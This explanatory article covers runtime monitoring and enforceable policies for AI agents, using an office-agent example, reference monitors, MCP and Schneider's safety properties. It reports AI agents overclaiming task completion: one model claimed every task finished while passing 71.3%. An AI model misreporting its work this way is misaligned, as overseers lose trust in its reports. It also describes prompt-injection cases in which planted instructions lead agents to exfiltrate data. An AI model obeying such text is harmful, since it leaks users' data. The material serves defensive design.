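# Runtime monitoring and specification-level guarantees for autonomous agents

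## What rules, agents, executors and monitors are

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and other software carries them out, often without a person approving each one. The people who deploy agents usually write rules for them. Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's actions against such a rule while it works. Computer scientists have long done this for ordinary software, where it is called runtime verification. A specification-level guarantee is a proof, completed before the agent starts, that every run will follow the rule as long as the stated assumptions hold.

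### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. In *Ring-0 by Default*, which compares agents with operating systems, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that such a model has no side effects and no memory between uses. They trace the shift from generating text to taking actions back to ReAct and Toolformer, two methods that interleaved a model's reasoning with calls to outside tools. Standard formats for those calls followed, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools.

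A tool is an operation that the deployer offers to the model, with a name and a description of its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
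3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without requesting a tool.

According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs a request to run the command `cat README.md` with the `shell` tool. Codex runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of such tool calls.

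The software that performs step 3 is the executor, though some papers use that word for the language model. Between steps 2 and 3, the request has been made but not carried out, so a rule can be applied at that point. In Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, the model determines which tools to call and the deployer controls whether the calls execute. However, the deployer does not always run the executor. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and the deployer's application usually receives the request and the result together, so a check inside that application comes too late to block the call.

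### An office agent with one rule

Take an office agent with three tools. `read_file` opens a file, `send_email` sends a message, and `run_shell` runs any command on the machine. The company has given it one rule: *send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file*.

An employee asks an agent to email the public price list to a client and to send the finance director a summary of the confidential merger plan. Here are two ways the work could go.

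| Event | Compliant run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request arrives | The employee's request arrives |
| 2 | `read_file(price_list)` | `read_file(price_list)` |
| 3 | `send_email(client, price list)` | `read_file(merger_plan)` |
| 4 | `read_file(merger_plan)` | `send_email(director, summary)` |
| 5 | `send_email(director, summary)` | `send_email(client, price list)` |
| 6 | The agent reports that it has finished | The agent reports that it has finished |

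Both runs contain the same four tool calls with the same arguments, but in a different order. Event 5 of the violating run breaks the rule, but nobody could tell from that call alone, because the identical call is allowed as event 3 of the compliant run.

The forbidden email also leaks nothing, since it contains a public price list. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to keep the merger plan inside the company, and "nothing outside after reading" is a blunt way to do that. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies a different rule to a very similar example, in which an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, then reads a sensitive internal file, then tries to email an outsider. The paper's rule blocks an outside email only if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. If the company counts its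 own staff and files as trusted, that rule would allow the price-list email. It would also allow an email containing the merger plan itself, provided no untrusted text had entered the run.

Neither rule refers to the agent's reasons. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that a security firm has hired out to probe a client's website for weaknesses. The agreement covers the client's own subdomains. In the paper's six-event trace, the agent requests a page within that scope and receives a redirect to a different domain. Later, hidden instructions in a web page cause it to try to send data to an attacker's server. Following the redirect and sending the data are both forbidden because their targets lie outside the agreed scope, even though the first looks like an honest mistake and the second results from an attack.

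### The basic terms, applied to the example

The sentence about confidential files is a *specification*, a statement of which behaviour is allowed. It is also a *policy*, because it sorts the agent's runs into permitted and forbidden ones. Some specifications are not policies, such as "`send_email` delivers each message to the address given and to no other", which describes how a tool should behave but does not limit what the agent may do with it.

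A *run* is one execution of the agent from start to stop, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of its events, as far as anyone observed them. Each column of the table is a trace. If the agent used `run_shell` to start a script that opened forty files, the run would include forty reads and the trace might contain one event. In symbols, a trace is a finite sequence e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, and the office rule holds if there is no pair i < j such that eᵢ reads a confidential file and eⱼ sends something outside. (Palumbo and colleagues give up the single sequence when several agents work at once, and record only which events came before, and so may have influenced, which others.)

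A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace as it grows and checks it against the policy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines one as a state μ together with a decision function. Given the current state, a tool t and its arguments, the function returns a response r, which is either Allowed or Denied, and a new state μ′:

mdecide μ t args = (r, μ′)

For the office rule two states are enough, *clean* and *exposed*. The monitor starts in *clean*, and the whole function fits in four lines:

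- In *clean*, a request to read a confidential file: Allowed, and the state becomes *exposed*.
- In *clean*, any other request: Allowed, and the state stays *clean*.
- In *exposed*, a request to send something outside: Denied, and the state stays *exposed*.
- In *exposed*, any other request: Allowed, and the state stays *exposed*.

On the violating run, the monitor moves to *exposed* at event 3, allows the email to the director at event 4 and denies the email to the client at event 5. The state changes at the request, before the file opens, so a failed read of a missing file still blocks later emails to outside addresses. The tool call does not specify which files are confidential or which addresses are outside the company, so the function needs that information from elsewhere. Someone also has to decide what counts as reading or sending inside a shell command, since `cat` opens files and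 `curl` can transmit them.

*Enforcement* means preventing the forbidden action from taking effect. A monitor that checked the log overnight would always find event 5, but the client would already have received the email that afternoon. With enforcement, the email is never sent, so the sequence of actions that take effect satisfies the rule even though the agent tried to break it.

The example also allows a small *specification-level guarantee* that no run contains an outside send after a confidential read. The proof needs two assumptions. *Complete mediation* means that every read and every send passes through the monitor before it takes effect. *Faithful observation* means that the facts supplied to the monitor, such as the file labels, are correct. The first confidential read puts the monitor in *exposed*, where it denies every outside send, and none of the four lines leads back to *clean*.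 The proof does not depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control. David and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind and check its formal core with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Palumbo and colleagues base their guarantee on the same two assumptions. If `run_shell` can send mail without passing through the monitor, complete mediation fails, and the proof is still valid but no longer describes the deployed agent.

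### Deciding and blocking

When the monitor outputs Denied, another component has to stop the email from being sent. In FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, a policy engine evaluates the rules and returns a verdict. Separate code, inserted where the agent's software calls its tools, suspends each call until the verdict arrives and then either releases the call or returns a refusal. The Agent SDK works similarly. The deployer registers a function, called a hook, that runs before a tool does and can reject the call. If the hook rejects a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

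The monitor decides whether a call is allowed, and the executor blocks the calls that the monitor denies. Authors often use "monitor" for both, but the distinction matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent opened the merger plan and the client still received an email afterwards. If the monitor recorded the email call as Allowed, the fault is in the policy or in the facts it was applied to, perhaps because nobody had labelled the file confidential. If the monitor recorded the call as Denied, or has no record of it, the monitor may be working correctly and the fault is in how the executor was connected to it.

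### The reference monitor

The standard for joining the two parts dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The panel it asked for advice worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs from inside. An agent with `run_shell` is in much the same position. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of authorized uses. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Anderson took that table from Graham and Denning (1972).

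The report sets three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking.

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests must be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

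*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains the size requirement as being capable of proof. It also separates deciding what is allowed from blocking what is not. An authorization mechanism represents what each user may access, and "controlled execution" keeps running programs within those limits.

Anderson tested GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against the requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence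 that the system was open to tampering, Anderson pointed to the number of successful break-ins.

By comparison, the office monitor is easy to check by hand because it has only four lines. But the code that looks up file labels and interprets email addresses must also be correct, and it will be longer. The monitor also differs from a fixed table of permissions, which has one cell for "this agent, email to clients" containing either yes or no. The office rule allows these emails before the agent accesses the merger plan and forbids them afterwards, so its monitor must keep some record of what the agent has done.

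### Where the rule can live

The simplest place to put a rule is in text that the model reads. For example, the deployer can write "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. This takes a minute, and the rule can use wording that no program could parse. But it adds nothing between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, and Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

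The rule can also be a formal policy that a program evaluates. Palumbo and colleagues write theirs in Datalog, a language that began as a way of querying databases. In that style the office rule takes one line:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Earlier(e, a), ConfidentialRead(e).
```

The rule denies an action *a* if *a* sends something outside and an earlier event *e* read a confidential file. It has an exact meaning, and a person can review it without knowing anything about the model. It still needs a monitor to evaluate it, an executor to apply the verdict, and correct facts about files and addresses.

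The deployer can instead build a restriction into the executor, such as a `send_email` that accepts only company addresses and a shell that has no network access. This requires no tracking of history and is hard to get wrong. But event 3 of the compliant run now fails, so the client never gets the price list. Palumbo and colleagues similarly object that sandboxing, which confines a program to limited files and connections, blocks some attacks but is typically too coarse and disables legitimate work.

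Deployed agents often have rules in more than one of these places, and the versions do not always cover the same actions. Codex, as Bolin describes it, adds a message to the model's input explaining the sandbox, including file permissions, network access and which folders are writable. The sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and must enforce their own limits. An office agent built this way could have the confidentiality rule in its prompt and an enforced restriction on `run_shell`, while an email tool from another supplier still sent messages to any address it received.

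## Why a written rule cannot enforce itself

The office rule can be in the system prompt, in a Datalog file or in the executor, and it means the same thing in each place. Whether the client receives the forbidden email depends on the software around the rule, however precisely the rule is written and in whatever notation.

### From a set of runs to a blocked email

Let P be the set of runs that a policy permits, and A the set of runs that the deployed agent can produce with its model, tools and executor. The agent complies if A ⊆ P, meaning that the policy permits every run the agent can produce. Writing the policy down defines P but doesn't change A unless something in the deployed system reads the policy and acts on it.

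Suppose the company has saved the Datalog version of the office rule in a file. Here are three ways to deploy it:

- The file sits in a folder that no program opens. At event 5 of the violating run, the client gets the email.
- A program evaluates the rule against the log every night, too late to stop the email.
- A program evaluates the rule before each tool call, and the executor holds the call until the verdict arrives. The email never leaves.

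The file is identical in all three cases, so its contents cannot explain the different outcomes. The third deployment can observe the proposed action, evaluate the rule, and stop the effect. The nightly program observes and evaluates but cannot stop anything. A person who approves each email by hand could evaluate the rule, and a network filter could stop the effect. Each of these tasks requires a person or a running program with access to the agent's actions, so a notation cannot perform them.

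### Standards that leave enforcement to others

Some widely used standards say explicitly that they cannot enforce their own rules. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages between a client, the part of an agent application that requests tools, and a server, which offers tools and runs them. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), sets out security principles, including that users must approve certain requests. It also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and lists what implementors should build instead, such as consent flows and access controls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes between the previous revision and the current one, dated 28 July 2026, and none of them concerns that passage.

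The protocol treats tool annotations similarly. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. The current revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post by the maintainers, explains that a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. The maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or sandboxing.

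The post describes good uses for annotations. They can trigger a confirmation prompt, or supply facts to a policy engine that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The second use is close to the office rule. If the company builds its monitor this way and the email supplier's server declares its tool closed-world, a monitor that relies on that annotation will allow event 5. A missing annotation is less of a problem, because the protocol treats tools as open-world by default. The maintainers advise combining annotations with other signals, and say that a proposal whose value depends on an annotation being true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

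Stronger wording in the standard does not enforce it. Servers "must" validate all tool inputs, but a developer can build one that does not, and it will still exchange messages with clients. Since the July revision, the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that has to remember a shopping basket between calls gives out an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` and expects it back with the next request. The protocol handles this identifier as an ordinary string. The Model Context Protocol guidance calls such a handle "a name, not a capability" when callers have to log in, and advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call. If a server's developer leaves out that check, anyone who learns the identifier could change the basket. SiliconANGLE, reporting on an analysis by the security company Akamai, says the revision shifts security decisions from the protocol to developers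 and operators. But the old sessions also needed software to keep them and to refuse requests that did not belong.

An older example is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the paths that automated crawlers should avoid. RFC 9309, the specification that Koster and colleagues published for it in 2022, states that these rules are not a form of access authorization. They work only if a crawler fetches the file, interprets it and obeys it. Otherwise, the web server sends the crawler the page as it would to any other visitor. The RFC also warns that listing a path makes it public, and it advises site owners who want to control access to use measures such as HTTP authentication, where the server requires credentials before it delivers anything.

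### When only the model applies the rule

Polite crawlers obey robots.txt, and a language model often follows the rules in its prompt, so a written rule can change A if its reader cooperates. The reader has to notice that the rule applies, judge the case and hold back, and the rule is only as reliable as the reader is at all three.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to several MCP servers, one of which an attacker controlled, and measured how often the attack spread to the other servers' tools. With no defence, it spread in 61.3% of cases. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation lowered the rate to 47.2%. Blocking all data flow between servers lowered it to 8.7%.

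Maloyan and Namiot compare the last two figures, but the two rules differ, since the prompt allowed transfers the user had confirmed. The prompt is better compared with their enforced version that requires user confirmation each time, which let 31.7% of attacks through. Agents completed 87.4% of their tasks under that version and 61.8% under the complete block, against 94.2% with no isolation. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents. Palumbo and colleagues also used agents with the policy only in the prompt as baselines for FORGE.

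A rule in the prompt can fail without any attacker. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks in which an agent uses tools to produce files and other results. The agent sees a task description, a workspace and a set of skills, instruction files for particular kinds of work. Tests hidden from the agent decide whether it passes. In one task, the agent must build a web page with a chart. The task description specifies the files' names and location, and the skill adds that the page must work offline with a local copy of D3, a charting library.

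Li, Ma and colleagues call requirements of this kind task directions, and they counted 509 of them in 87 real tasks. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to extract the directions. They chose it from seven candidates because it found 77 of the 81 directions they had marked in 14 practice tasks, more than any other model. The other six models extracted between 468 and 521 directions from the real tasks, so the total depends on which model is used. Of the 585 hidden test functions, 573 correspond broadly to some direction, but only 406 correspond in detail.

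Without any outside check, the seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions. The paper calls the shortfall an "understanding–execution gap", but nobody tested whether the agents understood the directions they failed to carry out, and some failures may be misreadings.

The agents' reports about their own work were even less reliable. Agents claimed to have completed tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they officially passed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best performer, passed 71.3% of the tasks but claimed to have completed every task. If an agent always reports success, a deployer can't use its reports to tell which runs succeeded.

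These figures don't all fit the paper's description of the runs. According to the paper, every valid run without outside checks ended in a claim of completion, so each model's gap should equal its failure rate. The two match for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 47.1% of its tasks and has a reported gap of 33.3 points, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max have similar mismatches. Some of those runs may have ended without a claim, which would make the paper's description wrong. If the description is right, the range of gaps should reach 47.1 points.

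### What SpecHarness enforces

Li, Ma and colleagues built SpecHarness so that an external runtime, rather than the agent, decides when the work is complete. The agent still plans, acts and asks to finish. The runtime keeps its own record of which requirements have been met, and it accepts the work only when current evidence supports every mandatory one.

The runtime cannot do this for everything in the instructions, so it begins by sorting them. Binding requirements can block an action or hold up completion. Advisory ones remain as guidance for the agent. The runtime abstains from judging some others, and leaves the rest of the text in the prompt as context. To become binding, a requirement has to meet four conditions:

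- It is mandatory.
- Its details, such as file paths, come from the source text.
- An authorized source can supply evidence about it.
- It has a validator, a small checking program, that passed a set of trial cases beforehand.

A validator must be deterministic and may use only what the trusted parts of the system can observe. "Save the page as `index.html`" can meet these conditions, whereas "make the chart easy to read" would stay advisory. Of 278 candidate validators for SkillsBench, 250 qualified, each tied to one binding requirement. Several directions can feed into one requirement, so 250 out of 509 is not the share that SpecHarness enforces. For 110 of the 250, the runtime could stop a forbidden action before it happened. For the other 140, it could check only after the agent had acted, in an isolated workspace.

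In the chart task, the runtime lets the agent write to the listed paths. It then inspects the workspace directly to see whether the files exist and the page loads the local library. If both conditions hold, it records a pass along with the versions of the files it inspected. If the agent edits `index.html` afterwards, the pass no longer counts and the check has to run again. The agent's statement that the page is ready has no effect on the record. In a separate test, the researchers made 248 changes to things that earlier checks had depended on. The full system never relied on an outdated result, while a version without this expiry rule would have accepted one every time.

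The table compares each model working alone with the same model under SpecHarness. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers runs that were accepted as complete but failed the hidden tests.

| Model | Directions satisfied | Tasks passed | Accepted but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 → 93.7 | 71.3 → 85.1 | 28.7 → 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 → 92.9 | 69.0 → 81.6 | 31.0 → 10.3 |
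| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 → 91.6 | 62.1 → 79.3 | 37.9 → 12.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.5 → 89.2 | 60.9 → 67.8 | 32.2 → 14.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.3 → 90.4 | 57.5 → 69.0 | 29.9 → 11.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.0 → 88.8 | 54.0 → 65.5 | 36.8 → 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 → 88.0 | 52.9 → 63.2 | 33.3 → 16.1 |

The average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of accepted failures fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The agents used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long, not counting the work of preparing the checks. On GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions governed by written guidelines, the average pass rate rose from 86.2% to 91.3%. GuideBench has no physical actions to block, so the runtime could only check the proposed answers.

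Unlike the agents working alone, those under SpecHarness also received the validators' findings while they worked and could repair what was wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete systems and did not isolate the effect of moving the final decision outside the agent. They also switched off individual parts and concluded that accepted failures rise most without the step that commits evidence to the record. But they report that this variant passed 81.6% of tasks and that 25.3% were accepted but failed, which adds up to more than 100%. The figures for AgentSpec, a rule-enforcement system used for comparison, also exceed 100% (78.2% and 24.1%). Neither pair is possible under the paper's definitions, so this part of the evidence should carry little weight until someone corrects it.

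Even the full system accepted work that failed the hidden tests in about one run in eight. Across the seven models, 164 runs failed under SpecHarness. The researchers attribute 35 of these failures to requirements outside the binding set and another 28 to a mismatch between the runtime's checks and the official tests. They therefore limit their guarantee to the binding requirements rather than everything the instructions ask for.

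### Languages with no way to express a violation

Some languages appear to enforce rules by themselves, because a programmer cannot write a valid program that breaks them. In a language with strict types, a programmer can define a type `CompanyAddress` and declare that `send_email` accepts nothing else. A program that emails a client then contains an error and never runs. A restricted language can go further and have no operation for sending anything outside the company. CaMeL, a design in which a special interpreter runs a program written by the model, draws on this idea.

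Python shows what is missing from this account. It lets a programmer write the same declaration:

```
def send_email(to: CompanyAddress, body: str): ...
```

Python's standard interpreter does not enforce such declarations. If a call passes this function a client's address, the interpreter runs it, and the email goes out unless the function's own code rejects the address. A separate program called a type checker can find the mistake, but only if someone runs it and acts on the result. A Java compiler, given an equivalent declaration, rejects the faulty call and produces no program to run. Both declarations express the same restriction, so enforcement depends on what the compiler or interpreter does with it. Even in Java, the code that creates a `CompanyAddress` has to check that the address belongs to the company.

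Tool definitions also need something to enforce them. An MCP server can publish a schema, a formal description of a tool's arguments, that requires the recipient to be one of twelve named employees. A request to email the client does not fit this schema, but the model can still produce it as text, so the server has to check the request against the schema and reject it. The restricted language likewise depends on its interpreter. If the language has no `send` operation, the text `send(client, plan)` has no effect because the interpreter contains no code to carry it out. An interpreter with an undocumented function for network access would break the rule without any change to the language's definition.

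Mathematicians have proved theorems about some typed languages. Such a theorem typically states that no program accepted by the type rules can perform certain forbidden operations, provided that programs run exactly as the language definition prescribes. The theorem therefore applies to a running agent only if the compiler, the interpreter and any outside code that the program calls are correct.

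Building a restriction into an interpreter is still often a good choice because it puts the rule in the executor, as when `send_email` accepts only company addresses.

### What the language contributes

A formal language does make the rule precise. "Outside the company" is ambiguous when the recipient is a contractor with a company email address, or a shared mailbox that forwards its messages to a client. Whoever writes `ExternalSend(a)` in Datalog has to decide whether it covers such cases. After that, two people who apply the rule to the same trace and the same facts will reach the same verdict. SpecHarness depends on this precision, since a requirement without a deterministic check could not become binding.

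Formal notation also lets the company analyze a rule before anyone uses it. Suppose the company adds a second rule, that the agent must answer every client request by email before the run ends. A program given both rules in formal notation can search for situations in which no run satisfies both, and it would quickly find one. If a client's request arrives after the agent has read the merger plan, answering would break the first rule and not answering would break the second. The company can resolve this conflict before an agent encounters it.

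The third contribution is a shared standard for judging the executor. If the policy defines P exactly, anyone with the trace and the facts can check whether the executor let a forbidden run through, and the company and its software supplier do not have to argue about what the rule meant. The standard also helps people find out what went wrong. On a fixed set of failed SkillsBench runs, Li, Ma and colleagues report that 96.2% of SpecHarness's failure reports identified the requirement, the failed condition and what to repair, against 42.5% for agents working alone. Those agents had no record of requirements, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having one. Even robots.txt provides such a standard. A site owner can compare the server's log with the file, show that a crawler fetched pages it had been asked to avoid, and then configure the server to refuse its requests.

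## Deciding whether a rule can be enforced by watching a run

A rule can be precise and still be impossible for a monitor to enforce. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is clear, but a monitor can never enforce it by stopping the agent. A company should check whether a monitor can enforce its rule before building one.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead examine the program's text, so they can draw conclusions about all its runs in advance.

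### Three conditions

At each step, the mechanism has a record of the steps so far and the step about to happen. It has no information about later steps or about what the agent would have done with different inputs, and it can intervene only by stopping the run. Schneider derived three conditions from these limits. As in the last section, P is the set of permitted runs and A is the set of runs the agent can produce. σ and ρ are any runs, finite or infinite, and τ is any finite run. τρ is τ continued by ρ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

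The rule has to judge each run separately. There must be a fixed set P such that

the agent complies ⇔ σ ∈ P for every σ ∈ A

The mechanism observes only the current run, so its decision to stop cannot depend on any other run. The test A ⊆ P already fits this restriction because it checks each run in A separately for membership in P. But Schneider counts any test on a whole set of runs as a policy, and some of those tests cannot be reduced to checking whether each run is in a set of permitted runs.

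A forbidden run must also stay forbidden however it continues:

τ ∉ P ⇒ τρ ∉ P for every ρ

Suppose a rule forbids τ but permits the longer run τρ. If the mechanism lets the agent complete τ so that ρ can follow, the agent might crash right after τ, leaving a forbidden run. The mechanism therefore has to prevent τ, which also prevents the permitted run τρ.

Finally, a forbidden run must already be forbidden after finitely many steps:

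σ ∉ P ⇒ σ[..i] ∉ P for some i

A mechanism that stops a run must stop it at a particular step. If a run never ends and the rule permits each of its finite beginnings, the mechanism never has grounds to stop it.

Now take any forbidden run σ. It has a finite beginning σ[..i] outside P, and every continuation of that beginning lies outside P too:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]ρ ∉ P for every ρ

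A *safety property* is a rule whose every violation shows at a definite point in the run and cannot be undone by what follows. A mechanism that only watches a run and stops it can therefore enforce only safety properties, and it cannot enforce all of those. Deadlines, for example, are safety properties it cannot enforce.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that allows or blocks each of a tool-using agent's actions before it takes effect. Ray proves that the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that permit at least one run and that its memory can track, provided the facts it receives are correct.

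### The automaton for "no send after file read"

Schneider also described the *security automaton*, a machine that can express any safety property. It has a set of states and a list of transitions, each labelled with a test on the agent's next step. If the step passes a transition's test, the automaton follows that transition and the agent proceeds; otherwise, the mechanism stops the run.

His first example forbids sending messages after reading files. It needs two states, which correspond to *clean* and *exposed* in the office monitor:

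- In *clean*, where the automaton starts, a FileRead leads to *exposed*. Any other step leads back to *clean*.
- In *exposed*, any step except a Send leads back to *exposed*. There is no transition for a Send.

If FileRead covers every file and Send covers every email, this automaton stops both runs of the office example at their first email, because the agent has already read the price list. To express the office rule, FileRead has to mean "reads a confidential file" and Send has to mean "sends something outside the company". The automaton then behaves as follows.

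| Event | Compliant run | State afterwards | Violating run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request arrives | *clean* | Request arrives | *clean* |
| 2 | Reads price list | *clean* | Reads price list | *clean* |
| 3 | Emails client | *clean* | Reads merger plan | *exposed* |
| 4 | Reads merger plan | *exposed* | Emails director | *exposed* |
| 5 | Emails director | *exposed* | Tries to email client | No transition, run stops |
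| 6 | Reports that it has finished | *exposed* | Never happens | |

The rule's meaning depends mostly on the two tests, and Schneider warns that Send must cover every way of sending a message, including well-hidden ones.

The office monitor refused one call and let the agent carry on, whereas Schneider's mechanism ends the run. According to Schneider, a mechanism that can do either can enforce the same set of rules as one that can only end the run. A later section covers other reasons the choice matters.

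### Rules that fit

Access control is the simplest safety property. If the agent may not open payroll files, every run that breaks this rule has a prefix that ends with an attempt to open one. Schneider gives an automaton for the permission table that Anderson used, in a version where users can grant and withdraw rights. The automaton's state is the table, which changes during the run.

Many rules that depend on history are safety properties too. Ray's examples include a daily limit on the money an assistant may transfer to any one recipient, and a rule that it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A monitor must store a running total for each recipient and day to enforce the limit, and a single yes-or-no value to enforce the revocation rule. In theory, a safety property can require unlimited memory, as in Schneider's example of a rule that a variable must always equal the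 sum of all its earlier values. He doubts that practical security policies need that much.

A monitor for such a rule has to store the right history. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Local Allow, Global Deny* with a calendar agent whose user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent, running Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that kept a running total, there were no violations in 60 runs, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

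### Rules that no finite run can break

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a *liveness property*, a rule that something must happen at some point. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still reply, so no finite part of a run can show that the rule has been broken.

The rule that an agent must eventually answer every question fails Schneider's conditions, whether or not a run that ends with an unanswered question counts as forbidden. If it does, a forbidden run can become a permitted one, because the agent might answer later. If only an endless wait is forbidden, every finite beginning of that wait is permitted, so the mechanism never has grounds to stop the agent. Stopping the agent would also prevent it from answering.

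Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually lead to a confirmation. Once the gate lets a payment through, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also prevents the run in which the confirmation would have arrived a moment later. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation came would avoid both problems, but it would have to edit the run as well as allow or refuse actions.

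Part of a liveness rule may still be enforceable. Schneider gives an automaton for a seller who has taken a customer's money. After the payment, the automaton's only transition is for providing the service, so the seller can't do anything else first. But the automaton can't prevent the seller from stopping altogether and keeping the money.

### Rules about runs that did not happen

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential interview, and it offers slot 11. The user is free at the same times in both runs, so either offer is acceptable by itself. Comparing the runs shows that the assistant's choice depended on why the user was busy, so someone who knew how it chose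 slots could learn about the interview from its offer.

Their rule against this kind of leak covers every pair of runs t and t′ that the agent can produce:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the ordinary input, such as the request for a meeting, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, such as the full calendar. D picks out the part of hi(t) that the assistant may reveal, which here is the free and busy times. The assistant's output is obs(t), and α keeps the details of it that matter to the rule, such as which slots the assistant offers and to whom. If everything the assistant may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same.

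A rule of this form is a *hyperproperty*, a rule about how the runs in a set compare with one another. No monitor that receives one run at a time can enforce it exactly, however good the model inside the monitor is. If an agent has only one possible run, t and t′ in the formula are the same run and the two disclosures are equal, so any run taken alone complies. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise an alarm, so it misses every leak.

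Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the two runs one action at a time, with 30 trials for each model. Eight never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless control. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in every trial and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30. The poor results on single runs follow from the proof, since one run alone doesn't reveal the leak. The results on paired runs show that the comparison is fairly easy for current models once someone sets it up, at least on invented cases this simple.

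Schneider had already noted an odder feature of leaks. He treats a leak as a correlation between a secret and something visible. Suppose an assistant picks Monday or Tuesday at random, whether or not there is an interview. The day reveals nothing. Now suppose a monitor stops the run whenever the assistant picks Monday and there is an interview, or picks Tuesday and there is none. The day then gives the interview away, and it was the monitor that created the leak by removing runs. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs from A never makes A ⊆ P false. (The formula above is stricter than Schneider's notion and forbids even the random choice.)

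Companies can instead deal with leaks by giving the scheduling assistant only the free and busy times, so that its offers cannot depend on anything else in the calendar. They can also compare runs offline, changing only the secret. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Because language models vary from run to run, these comparisons can give only statistical evidence, not proof.

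### Deadlines and other events that nobody can refuse

"Answer every client within 60 seconds" is a safety property, although it resembles the liveness rule about customers. If second 61 arrives without an answer, the agent has broken the rule and nothing later can repair it. Yet a monitor can't enforce the rule, because stopping the agent at second 60 doesn't prevent the deadline from passing.

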